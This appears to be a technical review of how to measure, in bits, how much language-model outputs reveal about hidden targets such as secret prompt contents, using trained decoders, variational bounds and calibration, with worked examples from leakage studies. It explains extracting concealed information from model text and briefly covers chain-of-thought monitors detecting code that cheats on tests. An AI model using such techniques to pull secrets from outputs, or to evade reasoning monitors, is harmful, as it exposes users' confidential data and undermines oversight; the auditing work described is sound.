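# Measuring how much model outputs reveal about a hidden target: variational bounds and learned critics

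## What a leakage figure in bits measures

Language models often work with information that the people reading their output should not have, such as a system prompt, a customer's record, or a password in a configuration file. A model can avoid quoting such an item and still write differently because of it. The mutual information between the hidden item and the output measures this dependence in bits. Researchers usually estimate it by training a second network to infer the item from the text. These estimates err in known directions, and the direction of the error determines which claims a figure can support.

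Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, ran a simple version of the experiment. They gave each of seven language models a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained its secret word. A guesser model (by default the one that wrote the stories) then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. For stories by Meta's Llama 4, the guesser was right in 79.3% of 420 trials. The clues were in the settings and imagery. For example, in one story written with the secret word "lighthouse", an old man climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

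### Entropy, divergence, mutual information and log loss

Write T for the hidden target, the quantity an observer tries to infer, and Z for the output, meaning everything the observer sees. Entropy measures the uncertainty about T before anyone looks at Z:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t).$$

Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, interpret a variable's entropy as the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to guess its value. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a random decimal digit has log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(T|Z) is the uncertainty about the target T that remains once the output Z is known, averaged over outputs.

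Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same values:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is the average penalty, in bits, for using q to predict draws from p. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Mutual information, which is what "leakage" means from here on, is the average reduction in uncertainty about T from seeing Z:

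$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T\mid Z) = D\big(p(z,t)\,\|\,p(z)\,p(t)\big).$$

In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) start from the second expression, the divergence between the distribution of true output-target pairs and that of pairs matched at random. It is zero exactly when output and target are independent. Hernández and Samengo use a third form, which is often the easiest to picture. It is the divergence of the distribution of T after seeing a particular output from its distribution beforehand, averaged over outputs.

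The last definition concerns a decoder, a network that reads Z and outputs a probability q for each possible value of T. Its log loss is the average negative log probability that it gives to the true value:

$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(T\mid Z)\big].$$

No decoder can bring this below H(T|Z), so H(T) − L(q) never exceeds the leakage, the fact on which decoder bounds rest.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) report log loss directly, calling it "channel entropy". They put random numbers in the prompts of eight commercial models with an instruction to keep them secret, then trained decoders on the models' answers to unrelated requests. For a two-digit secret, a decoder that learns nothing scores 6.64 bits and a perfect one scores 0. The best decoder reached 0.54 bits on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.62 on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano.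 Subtracting these from 6.64 gives leakage of about 6.1 bits and 0.02 bits. (Each is the best result over many prompts and decoders, which can slightly overstate leakage.) On the larger GPT-5.4, the decoders got 99.5% of digits right, but the lowest log loss was 3.09 bits. The two figures may come from different configurations, but a single configuration could produce both, because a decoder can rank the right digit first nearly every time while giving it only a modest probability, which raises the log loss.

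### A one-bit example

Let T be a fair hidden bit, such as whether a flag in the prompt is on or off. Suppose one feature of the output, perhaps whether the answer opens with a greeting, equals T with probability 0.8, and the rest of the text is unrelated to T. Let h(p) be the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p.

Before seeing anything, the observer faces H(T) = 1 bit. After seeing the feature, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2 whichever way it came out, so the remaining uncertainty is

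$$h(0.8) = 0.8\times 0.322 + 0.2\times 2.322 = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 \text{ bits},$$

and the leakage is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats.

The divergence form gives the same answer and shows where it comes from. The two matching pairs of feature and target each have probability 0.4, the two mismatched pairs 0.1, and under independence all four would have 0.25. Hence

$$I = 0.8\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.542 - 0.264 = 0.278.$$

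In four cases out of five, the feature raises the probability the observer assigns to the true value, a gain of 0.678 bits, and in the fifth it lowers that probability, a loss of 1.322 bits. The leakage is the average over all five cases, so an observer who guesses right 80% of the time has lost only 28% of the uncertainty.

A decoder that gives probability 0.8 to the value the feature indicates has a log loss of 0.722 bits, the lowest possible. A decoder that gives it 0.99 makes the same guesses but has a log loss of 1.34 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would score by ignoring the text.

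The leakage figure also doesn't depend on whether a feature usually matches T or usually differs from it. A feature that equals T with probability 0.2 leaks the same 0.278 bits, because an observer who knows this can reverse every reading. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid anything associated with the secret word, GPT-5.4 as guesser picked the right story in only 8.8% of trials. A yes/no guess on balanced trials carries at least 1 − h(accuracy) bits about the right answer. If the measured rates are exact, that is 0.57 bits for GPT-5.4, against 0.26 bits for Llama 4, which was right in 79.3% of trials. GPT-5.4's guesses were nearly always wrong but carried about twice as much information. Using that information requires knowing to flip the answers, which a batch of stories with known secrets would show.

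### Why counting fails on text

The obvious way to estimate leakage is to tally how often each output occurs with each target and put the frequencies into the formula. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. In the one-bit example, with the feature already singled out, it works well. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives its average error: for variables with r and s possible values and n samples, the estimate comes out too high by about

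$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n} \text{ nats},$$

even when the variables are independent. For a two-by-two table and 100 samples the excess is 0.005 nats, small beside 0.193. It does not take much to spoil this. In Bâ's worked case, three age classes of driver against four classes of insurance claim, the excess at 100 samples is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value of 0.0097.

*Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) gives the intuition that a small sample varies less than its source, so estimates of entropy, which measures variability, come out low. Conditional entropy is underestimated more, because each condition has only a share of the samples. Mutual information is entropy minus conditional entropy, so its estimate comes out high.

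Text is the extreme case. Suppose we collect 1,000 different stories, 500 written with T = 0 and 500 with T = 1. Each story occurs once, with one value of T, so the tallied probability of that value given the story is 1. The tallied conditional entropy is therefore 0, and the estimate is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the whole entropy of T. Shuffling the labels at random would remove any leakage, but the estimate would still be 1 bit because the calculation doesn't use the content of the stories.

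Subtracting the known bias does not help because Bâ's formula assumes a fixed set of categories and a sample that grows large relative to it. Setting s to 1,000, the number of distinct outputs, gives a correction of 0.72 bits and leaves 0.28 bits. By coincidence, this is also the true value in the one-bit example, but here it comes from shuffled labels.

Hernández and Samengo built an estimator for this kind of problem, where the target has few values and the output has very many. It estimates the strength of the dependence from outputs that occur more than once, because an output seen once doesn't change the likelihood. Repeats appear only when the number of samples is at least on the order of the square root of the effective number of outputs. If stories had only 100 bits of entropy, that would require about 2⁵⁰ stories, or about a million billion.

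On new data, the tally underestimates leakage instead. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019), which estimates an observer's smallest achievable error rate rather than mutual information, notes that when an output is absent from the sample, counting can only return the most common secret. The table that shows total leakage on its own 1,000 stories therefore does no better than chance on the next one. The paper also notes that LeakWatch, an established counting tool, needs far more examples than the number of secrets times the number of outputs.

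A trained network avoids this problem by treating different texts as alike. Two stories that each mention a spiral staircase and a great lens can count as evidence for the same word even if they share no sentence. However, the estimate leaves out any regularity the network fails to learn.

### Why one reader's result is a floor

The data processing inequality makes that price precise. Let G be anything computed from the output alone: a guess, a summary, a decoder's list of probabilities. Then

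$$I(G;T) \le I(Z;T).$$

Processing can lose information about T but cannot create it, and Foresti and colleagues add that reversible processing loses none. Any information about T that a reader recovers from a text was therefore already in the text, which may also contain information the reader missed.

If the text in the one-bit example has a second feature that also equals T with probability 0.8, and the two features' errors are independent, the features agree 68% of the time. When they agree, they equal T in 94% of cases, which leaves 0.323 bits of uncertainty about T. They disagree the other 32% of the time, and the full bit of uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty is 0.539 bits, so the text leaks 0.461 bits. A reader who knows only about the first feature still finds 0.278 bits, which is correct for that feature but underestimates the leakage from the whole text.

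Real readers differ by similar amounts. In Holtzman and West's test, DeepSeek V3.2 matched words to its own stories 77.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 86.7% on the same stories. By the conversion above, this raises the floor from 0.23 to 0.43 bits, though the text is the same. The figure also depends on what the reader can see. Fairoze and colleagues used only sampled text, and they note that their measurements are a lower bound on what an observer with access to the model's internals could extract. Sampled text is itself derived from the model's token probabilities.

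The inequality is guaranteed only if the decoder predicts T from the output alone. If the decoder can also infer T from a file name or the order of the samples, its score may exceed the leakage. The inequality also applies to exact averages, and a score from a finite sample can exceed the true value by chance.

### Two senses of "conservative"

A lower bound on leakage is conservative only when it supports a claim that at least a certain amount leaks. A weak decoder can only underestimate leakage, so using the bound to claim that no more than that amount leaks can make the model look safer than it is. If a developer trains a poor decoder and measures 0.01 bits, the figure mostly reflects the quality of the decoder and doesn't show that the model leaks little.

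*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) compares the directions in which two kinds of estimate err. Variational lower bounds, which include both decoder bounds and bounds from critics (networks that score how well an output and a target go together), may systematically understate dependence when the network is the wrong kind or has had too little training. Plug-in counting overstates dependence on average, but a single estimate can still fall below the true value, so it isn't a guaranteed upper bound for claims of safety. On free text, counting returns the full entropy of T whatever the model does.

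One reader scoring at chance is weak evidence that a text leaks nothing. In Holtzman and West's data, DeepSeek V3.2 scored exactly 50.0% when reading GPT-5.4's stories, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.9% on the same stories. That is significantly below chance, so the stories did vary with the word.

The other example is the short jokes, which Holtzman and West describe as producing zero leakage because guessers matched words to jokes at rates near chance. But they also report that Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke, about atoms, for 11 of the 15 secret words, and another, set in a library, for the remaining four and in all 15 runs without a secret. These counts give about 0.5 bits of information about whether the prompt held a secret. The secret may not be the cause, since the two kinds of prompt also differ in their other wording. The guessers were asked only which word went with which joke, so their near-chance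 results could not rule out this kind of dependence.

Showing that little information leaks requires an upper bound, which is harder to obtain than a lower bound. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) shows that an upper bound is possible when the distribution of one variable given the other is known, whereas most lower bounds need only samples.

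## Defining the target, the outputs and the sample

Before training any network, an auditor has to define the hidden target T, what the observer sees, and which samples to compute the score from. Each decision changes the quantity being estimated, and some determine the result before anything is measured.

### Planted targets and targets found in the wild

A target is easiest to work with when the experimenter plants it. Fairoze and colleagues drew their secret numbers uniformly at random, so H(T) is known exactly (log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, per digit) and adds no error to the estimate H(T) − L(q).

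Avsian and Heck (2026) plant a secret word as the target in *SNEAK*, a benchmark adapted from a party game. A model sees a category, a list of 10 to 12 words from it, and the secret word, which is on the list. It must write a short message that shows a partner it knows the secret without giving the word away. Each word serves as the secret in turn, so H(T) is 3.58 bits for a 12-word list. The reader gives each candidate a probability, as log loss requires, but the paper reports the average probability of the secret, not the average of its logarithm. For GPT-5.4's messages, that average works out at about 0.54. The bound from these readers is therefore at most about 2.7 bits. Its exact value can't be calculated from the average probability, because a few confident mistakes can raise the log loss a lot while barely changing that average.

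When a target occurs naturally in the data, such as a health condition in a customer's record, the auditor doesn't set its distribution and has to estimate H(T). Any error in that estimate carries over in full to the leakage figure. Suppose a flag is on in 90% of prompts, so H(T) is 0.469 bits, but the auditor assumes a fair flag and uses 1 bit. A decoder that ignores the text and always assigns a 90% probability to "on" has a log loss of 0.469 bits, so the auditor would report 0.531 bits of leakage where there may be none. Underestimating H(T) only weakens the lower bound.

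A drawback of planted secrets is that random digits lack the structure of real secrets, such as PINs that are dates. Fairoze and colleagues note that this structure could either help or hinder an observer.

### What the observer sees

The output Z may be the answer text alone, or it may include the model's reasoning text or the probabilities it gave to each token. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, compared four versions: answer text, answer text with reasoning, answer text with token probabilities, and all three. Adding an output can't lower the true leakage, because

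$$I(Z_1,Z_2;T) = I(Z_1;T) + I(Z_2;T\mid Z_1),$$

and the last term, the information that the second output adds to the first, is never negative.

Reasoning text can reveal sensitive conclusions that the answer leaves out. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined 4,000 replies from four models for such conclusions. They appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 2,855 replies, only in the reasoning in 440, and only in the answer in 402. Including the reasoning therefore raises the share of replies with a leak from 81% to 92%.

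The choice of Z can reverse a comparison. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut the share of final answers that leaked protected records from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked them in either the reasoning or the final answer. Both studies count explicit disclosures, so they would miss clues like the spiral staircase in the lighthouse story.

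Token probabilities can matter even more. In the one-bit example, suppose the probability that the model opens with a greeting is 0.8 when the flag is on and 0.2 when it is off. One sampled answer leaks 0.278 bits. If the observer also sees the probability of a greeting, the same answer leaks the full bit, because that probability identifies the flag.

### Giving the reader the prompt

An observer often knows the visible request that produced the output, and usually wrote it. Write X for this request, which excludes the secret. The leakage to a reader who has it is the conditional mutual information

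$$I(Z;T\mid X) = H(T\mid X) - H(T\mid Z,X).$$

If the experimenter chooses prompts independently of T, the prompt alone carries no information about T, and

$$I(Z;T\mid X) = I(Z,X;T) \ge I(Z;T).$$

Measuring leakage without the prompt can miss all of it. Suppose the greeting matches the flag 80% of the time on half of the prompts and differs from it 80% of the time on the other half. Overall, the greeting matches the flag half the time, so a reader without the prompt learns nothing about the flag. A reader with the prompt knows which half it belongs to and gets 0.278 bits of information about the flag from the greeting.

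When prompts depend on T, the information they reveal about T must be counted separately from what the outputs reveal. SNEAK has 1,394 combinations of category and secret, so identifying one takes 10.4 bits. The category alone supplies 6.9 bits, so the message can supply only about 3.6 more. Prompts also come to depend on T when an observer picks each one after reading earlier answers, because later prompts reflect what those answers revealed. In that case Z should be the whole conversation.

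Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use a reader that sees only the prompt as their baseline. Their subject is monitors that read a model's reasoning Z to predict some attribute Y of its final output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. They prove that the best possible monitor beats the best prompt-only reader by at most

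$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

in accuracy. If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats about the attribute, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

### Several responses to one secret

An observer may see more than one answer written with the same secret. In the one-bit example, two answers with independent errors together leak 0.461 bits, less than 2 × 0.278 = 0.556, because the second partly repeats information from the first. The total cannot exceed H(T), which is 1 bit here.

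| Answers seen | Leakage (bits) | Answers × 0.278 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 0.764 | 1.390 |
| 10 | 0.935 | 2.781 |

Each of the first few answers removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty. In *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020) prove that a family of measures that includes ordinary mutual information approaches its limit exponentially fast as observations accumulate, if the observations are independent given T. The limit is H(T) if every value of T gives a different distribution of outputs, but no number of answers can separate two values that give the same distribution.

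In one derivation, Kaneko and Baldwin write the leakage from N responses as N × I(Z;T). For responses that are independent given T, this is only an upper limit. Their conclusion, a minimum number of queries, still holds because it needs only the upper limit. But an auditor who multiplied a measured value of I(Z;T) by the number of responses would overstate the leakage.

Answers within one conversation can also leak more together than the sum of what each leaks alone, because later answers depend on earlier ones. Suppose the first answer contains a random bit, and the second repeats that bit when T = 0 and flips it when T = 1. The two answers together leak 1 bit, although neither leaks anything alone.

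### Definitions that spoil the figure

A target computed from the output itself makes the measurement empty. Kaneko and Baldwin define T as a fixed function of the model's reply, such as a flag for whether an attack succeeded, and all four of their versions of Z include the reply's text. Anyone holding the reply can compute such a flag, so H(T|Z) is 0 and I(Z;T) equals H(T) whatever the model does. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, the "leakage" is 0.469 bits. If they succeed 1% of the time, it is 0.081 bits. (In their attacks on system prompts, the flag also depends on the real prompt, to which they compare the reply, so the identity need not be exact there.)

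The problem goes away when the observer can't see the output that defines the target. Anwar and colleagues compute their attribute Y from the final output O, but the monitor receives only the prompt and the reasoning. They also show that the information the reasoning gives about the output is the sum of the information it gives about the attribute and the information it gives about the rest of the output once the attribute is known. Reasoning may therefore reveal a great deal about the output and nothing about the attribute. For example, it might reveal a program's variable names but not whether the program cheats, so leakage has to be measured separately for each target.

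Prompts that correlate with the target cause a different error, because the measurement then includes information that the model didn't supply. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports this problem in eight datasets for membership inference, the task of telling whether a model trained on a given text. In one of them, WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and the others date from 2023 or later. A classifier that used only the words on the page, without querying a model, identified 94.7% of the training texts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

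Matching the two groups afterwards doesn't reliably fix this. Another dataset, LAION-MI, was built by translating foreign captions into English and keeping a subset in which the two groups were hard to tell apart on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a blind classifier still caught 8.9% of the training examples, while the best attack caught 2.5%.

One remedy is to measure what a reader can infer without the model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gets this baseline by replacing the model with one trained on entirely different data while keeping the labels, and counts only accuracy above the baseline as a signal. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) makes the stronger claim that nobody can evaluate a membership inference attack without proper samples of the case in which the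 model did not train on the text.

Planting a secret at random supplies the missing case, as long as the rest of the prompt stays the same. It did not stay the same in one of Holtzman and West's tests, where Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished stories written with a secret from stories written without one 80.2% of the time. The prompt for stories with a secret included an instruction to keep a word hidden, while the prompt for the others was only "You are a creative writer," so the instruction itself may have changed the stories.

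### Splitting by instance and by value

A trained decoder must be scored on samples it was not trained on. For each model and secret length, Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten responses for each combination of secret and prompt. They assigned 80% of the secrets to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, and kept all responses to one drawn secret in the same set. This is a split by instance, so a value drawn twice can appear in both the training and test sets. All 63 distinct two-digit values in the test set also occurred in training, but only 5 of the 98 four-digit values and none of the eight-digit values did.

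A split by instance measures what an observer could learn after collecting sample outputs for the possible values. Collecting them is realistic for a two-digit secret but not feasible for an eight-digit one. A split by value keeps every instance of certain values out of training, so it tests whether the decoder has learned a rule that extends to values it was not trained on.

When secrets are short, splitting by value leaves few to test on. Holding out a tenth of the 100 two-digit numbers leaves only ten. The split can also push scores below chance. If 37 is held out, the training data contain slightly fewer numbers that begin with 3, and a decoder that learns nothing from the text will lean towards other first digits. This may partly explain why one decoder for GPT-5.4 nano got only 4% to 6% of digits right on ten held-out secrets, where chance is 10%. Such a score doesn't necessarily mean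 that the outputs carry reversed information.

Splitting by individual response is worse than either, because answers to the same secret appear in both the training and test sets. With eight-digit secrets, a decoder could learn to recognise each of the 1,000 drawn secrets and reach a log loss near zero. The formula would then give 26.6 bits, although identifying one of 1,000 secrets takes only about 10 bits.

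Other features shared by a classifier's training and test sets can also inflate its score. On a dataset of book excerpts, Das and colleagues measured how often their blind classifier ranked a text from the language model's training data above a text from outside it. The score was 91.4%, but it fell to 80.3% when no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test sets.

### Fifteen secret words

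Holtzman and West's study of May 2026 shows how much these choices matter. They planted 15 words: five concrete (such as "violin"), five abstract (such as "patience") and five neutral (such as "invoice"). The reader was a prompted language model with no training on the task, so the study didn't need separate training and test sets. The table gives each model's accuracy on the two-way choice when reading its own stories, which it wrote under either an instruction not to reveal the word or a stronger instruction to avoid anything associated with it. The bits are 1 − h(accuracy).

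| Writer | "Don't reveal" | Bits | "Actively hide" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

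These bits measure information about which of two stories matches a word, which has 1 bit of entropy, rather than about the secret word itself, which has log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits, if all 15 words are equally likely. Measuring information about the secret word would require a reader that assigns a probability to every candidate, as in SNEAK. Holtzman and West also let readers guess the word, with up to 20 attempts per story, and this ranked the models differently. Opus named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials and Llama 4 in 8, although Llama 4 did slightly better on the two-way choice.

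Changing one element of the design often changed the score as much as changing the model did. With 15 nouns sampled from a frequency list, Llama 4's score dropped from 79.3% to 66.4%, or from 0.26 to 0.08 bits. Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised DeepSeek's score from 77.6% to 93.6%, or from 0.23 to 0.66 bits.

The results also depended on which model read the stories. Opus did better than DeepSeek on DeepSeek's stories, but worse than the writers themselves on stories by Llama 4 (76.7%) and Sonnet (66.2%). This complicates the finding that Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leak nothing detectable while one with 70 billion scores 84%. If the small models read their own stories, which was the default, they may have missed information that the stories revealed.

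The number of trials overstates the evidence. Fifteen words form 105 pairs, and testing each pair in both orders, with each word as the target, gives exactly 420 trials. This count is consistent with one story per word, as is Holtzman and West's remark about "15 *actively hide* stories" from Sonnet. If so, each story would appear in 56 trials, and one unusual story could affect all of them. GPT-5.4's results did vary widely by word, from right every time for "entropy" to never right for "bracket".

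The paper's significance tests treat the trials as independent, which would give a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points around chance (50%). But if the stories have nothing to do with the words and the reader ranks the stories consistently, a word's own story is equally likely to land anywhere among the 15, and the average over all words has a standard deviation of up to about 8 points. Llama 4's 79.3% and GPT-5.4's 8.8% are still far from chance with this larger standard deviation. GPT-5.4's 41.9% is only about one standard deviation below chance, so it could be luck. However, GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% on two other word lists (41.0% and 32.6%), which makes a real effect more likely.

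## Bounding leakage with a trained decoder

Accuracy ignores how sure a reader was of each guess, so it gives only a crude floor on leakage. A decoder that gives a probability to every possible value of the target T can support a better one. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, showed that any such decoder q, with log loss L(q), satisfies

$$I(Z;T) \ge H(T) - L(q).$$

Their algorithm alternately improves an encoder and a decoder to find the best way to encode a signal for a noisy channel. An auditor cannot change the model that produced the outputs, which corresponds to the encoder, so the auditor can only improve the decoder.

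### Deriving the bound and its gap

Take a single output z. Let p(t|z) be the true posterior, meaning the probability of each value of the target given that output, and let q(t|z) be the decoder's estimate of it. The decoder's expected log loss on this output splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_t p(t|z)\log_2 q(t|z) = -\sum_t p(t|z)\log_2 p(t|z) + \sum_t p(t|z)\log_2\frac{p(t|z)}{q(t|z)}.$$

On the right-hand side, the uncertainty that z leaves even for a perfect reader comes first, followed by the KL divergence of the true posterior from the decoder's. Averaging over outputs turns the left side into L(q) and the uncertainty into H(T|Z). Subtracting from H(T) then gives

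$$H(T)-L(q) = I(Z;T) - \mathbb{E}_z\Big[D\big(p(t|z)\,\|\,q(t|z)\big)\Big].$$

Poole and colleagues write the gap between the leakage and H(T) − L(q) as the average KL divergence between the true posterior and the decoder's. A KL divergence is never negative, so H(T) − L(q) cannot exceed the leakage. The gap is zero only when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right.

The bound therefore holds for any decoder, even one that is badly trained or trained on another model's outputs, because the decoder's mistakes can only lower the bound. Some mistakes lower it far more than others, since the divergence weights each value by how often it actually occurs. If the decoder assigns zero probability to a value that then occurs, the log loss is infinite.

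The formula also needs H(T), which is known when the secrets are planted. Poole and colleagues note that when H(T) is unknown, one can still compare how much two outputs reveal about the same target, since the entropy cancels. But this comparison can err in either direction, because each lower bound can fall short of the true leakage by a different amount. A change to a model may therefore appear to reduce leakage when it has only made the outputs harder for the decoder to read.

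### From samples to a figure in bits

The auditor divides the output-target pairs into three sets. The decoder is trained on the largest set to minimise log loss, which raises the bound because H(T) is fixed. The auditor uses the second set, for validation, to decide when to stop training and to correct the decoder's confidence. The auditor then computes the average log loss on the third, held-out set and subtracts it from H(T).

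If a network is scored on training pairs it has memorised, the leakage estimate would equal H(T), just as it does with counting. Scoring on held-out pairs avoids this, but the score still varies with the sample and needs a confidence interval before it can serve as a guaranteed lower bound.

The decoder must put a probability on the true value, which is easy when the possible values form a short list. It also works for a string of digits, because the decoder can predict them one at a time and the log losses add up. How it predicts them matters, however. Suppose an answer narrows a two-digit secret to 37 or 73. A decoder that predicts the second digit after learning the first has a total log loss of 1 bit, while one that predicts each digit separately has a loss of 2 bits. (Targets that the decoder can neither list nor build up in steps call for a critic instead.)

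### The same accuracy, three different bounds

The feature in the one-bit example leaks 0.278 bits. Suppose three decoders all guess the value it indicates, so each is right 80% of the time. They differ only in the probability they assign to that guess.

| Stated confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Log loss | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.621 | 1.515 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
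| 0.80 | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 1.340 | −0.340 |

Only the decoder with 80% confidence recovers the full leakage. It is calibrated, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines the term, because 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right.

Overconfidence lowers the bound more than underconfidence does. A confidence of 0.65, which is 15 points too low, lowers it by 0.078 bits, while a confidence of 0.95, which is 15 points too high, lowers it by 0.202 bits. Above a confidence of about 0.96, the bound is negative. Leakage can't be negative, so the auditor can then report zero, but that zero is not evidence that the text is safe. Barber and Agakov also got negative bounds when comparing decoders for mobile-phone signals, and left those few results out of their plot.

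Neural networks tend to be overconfident, which raises their log loss. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. During one stage of training a 110-layer image classifier, they found that its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss rose. An auditor who picked the most accurate version of such a decoder would get a weaker lower bound on leakage than an earlier version would have given.

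### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts a trained decoder with a single number β:

$$q_\beta(t|z) = \frac{q(t|z)^{\beta}}{\sum_{t'} q(t'|z)^{\beta}}.$$

A β below 1 flattens the probabilities, and a β above 1 sharpens them. For a yes/no target, the adjustment raises the decoder's odds to the power β. For the decoder that assigns its guesses a probability of 0.99, β = 0.30 changes the odds from 99 to 1 to the correct 4 to 1. The decoder that assigns 0.65 needs β = 2.24. After the adjustment, both decoders reach the full 0.278 bits, and their guesses stay the same.

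The auditor chooses the β that gives the lowest log loss on the validation set. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the loss is a convex function of β, which makes the search easy. At the best β, the average loss the decoder would have if its probabilities were correct equals its actual average loss.

Mattei and Loureiro also identify a case that matters for leakage, in which the decoder gets every validation example right. The loss then keeps falling as β grows, so the fit drives the confidence towards 100%. If the validation set is small, the perfect record may be luck, and one mistake on the held-out data would produce a very large loss. They suggest requiring β ≤ 1, so that scaling can never make the decoder more confident, or adding a slight penalty to the fit. The limit on β is safe, but it prevents scaling from improving a decoder that is accurate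 but underconfident.

Temperature scaling also preserves the decoder's ranking of the values, so it can't correct guesses that are reliably wrong. A decoder for a fair bit might be right only 8.8% of the time, as GPT-5.4 was when it matched words to stories. The best temperature would flatten its probabilities to 50:50, giving a bound of zero. Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues describe, fits a slope and an offset to the decoder's score. A negative slope would reverse the guesses and recover 0.57 bits.

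### What recalibration cannot recover

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split log loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible relabelling of the decoder's probabilities. Write G for the list of probabilities that the decoder outputs. The refinement error is then H(T|G), and the approximation gap becomes

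$$\underbrace{I(Z;T)-I(G;T)}_{\text{information the decoder discarded}} + \underbrace{L(q)-H(T|G)}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

By the data processing inequality, the discarded part is never negative. In the version of the one-bit example with two independent features, the text leaks 0.461 bits. A decoder that uses only one feature and predicts with 0.99 confidence gives a bound of −0.340 bits, which is 0.801 bits too low. Recalibration removes 0.618 bits of this gap. The remaining 0.183 bits come from the feature the decoder hasn't learned to use, and only a better decoder can recover them.

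Berta and colleagues show that the two errors usually reach their minimums at different stages of training, so stopping when validation loss is lowest is a compromise between them. They recommend fitting a temperature after every pass through the data and keeping the version with the lowest loss after scaling. This helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 samples, but the results were noisier on small ones. Leakage studies often have only a hundred or so secrets in their validation sets, so the gain there is less certain.

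### Two-digit secrets in commercial models

Fairoze and colleagues' experiment on planted numbers is the fullest use so far of trained decoders on the outputs of commercial models. Most of their decoders are Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, fine-tuned to read an answer and give a probability for each digit of the secret. The following lower bounds on leakage are the 6.64 bits of a two-digit secret minus the lowest held-out log loss (their "channel entropy").

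| Model | Lowest log loss | Floor (bits) | Best accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 6.10 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 | 4.58 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 | 3.70 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 | 3.55 | 99.5% |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 | 1.43 | 94.5% |

The floors differ by a factor of more than four, although accuracy is high for every model in the table. The best decoders for Opus and Gemini recovered every test secret exactly. If that success rate held for all secrets, both models' outputs would leak the full 6.64 bits.

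The missing 2.06 bits for Opus come from the decoder's low confidence in correct answers. The lowest log loss over all configurations was 2.06 bits, so the decoder that got every secret right must have lost at least that much. It ranked the right number first among 100 every time, but typically gave it a probability of 24% or less.

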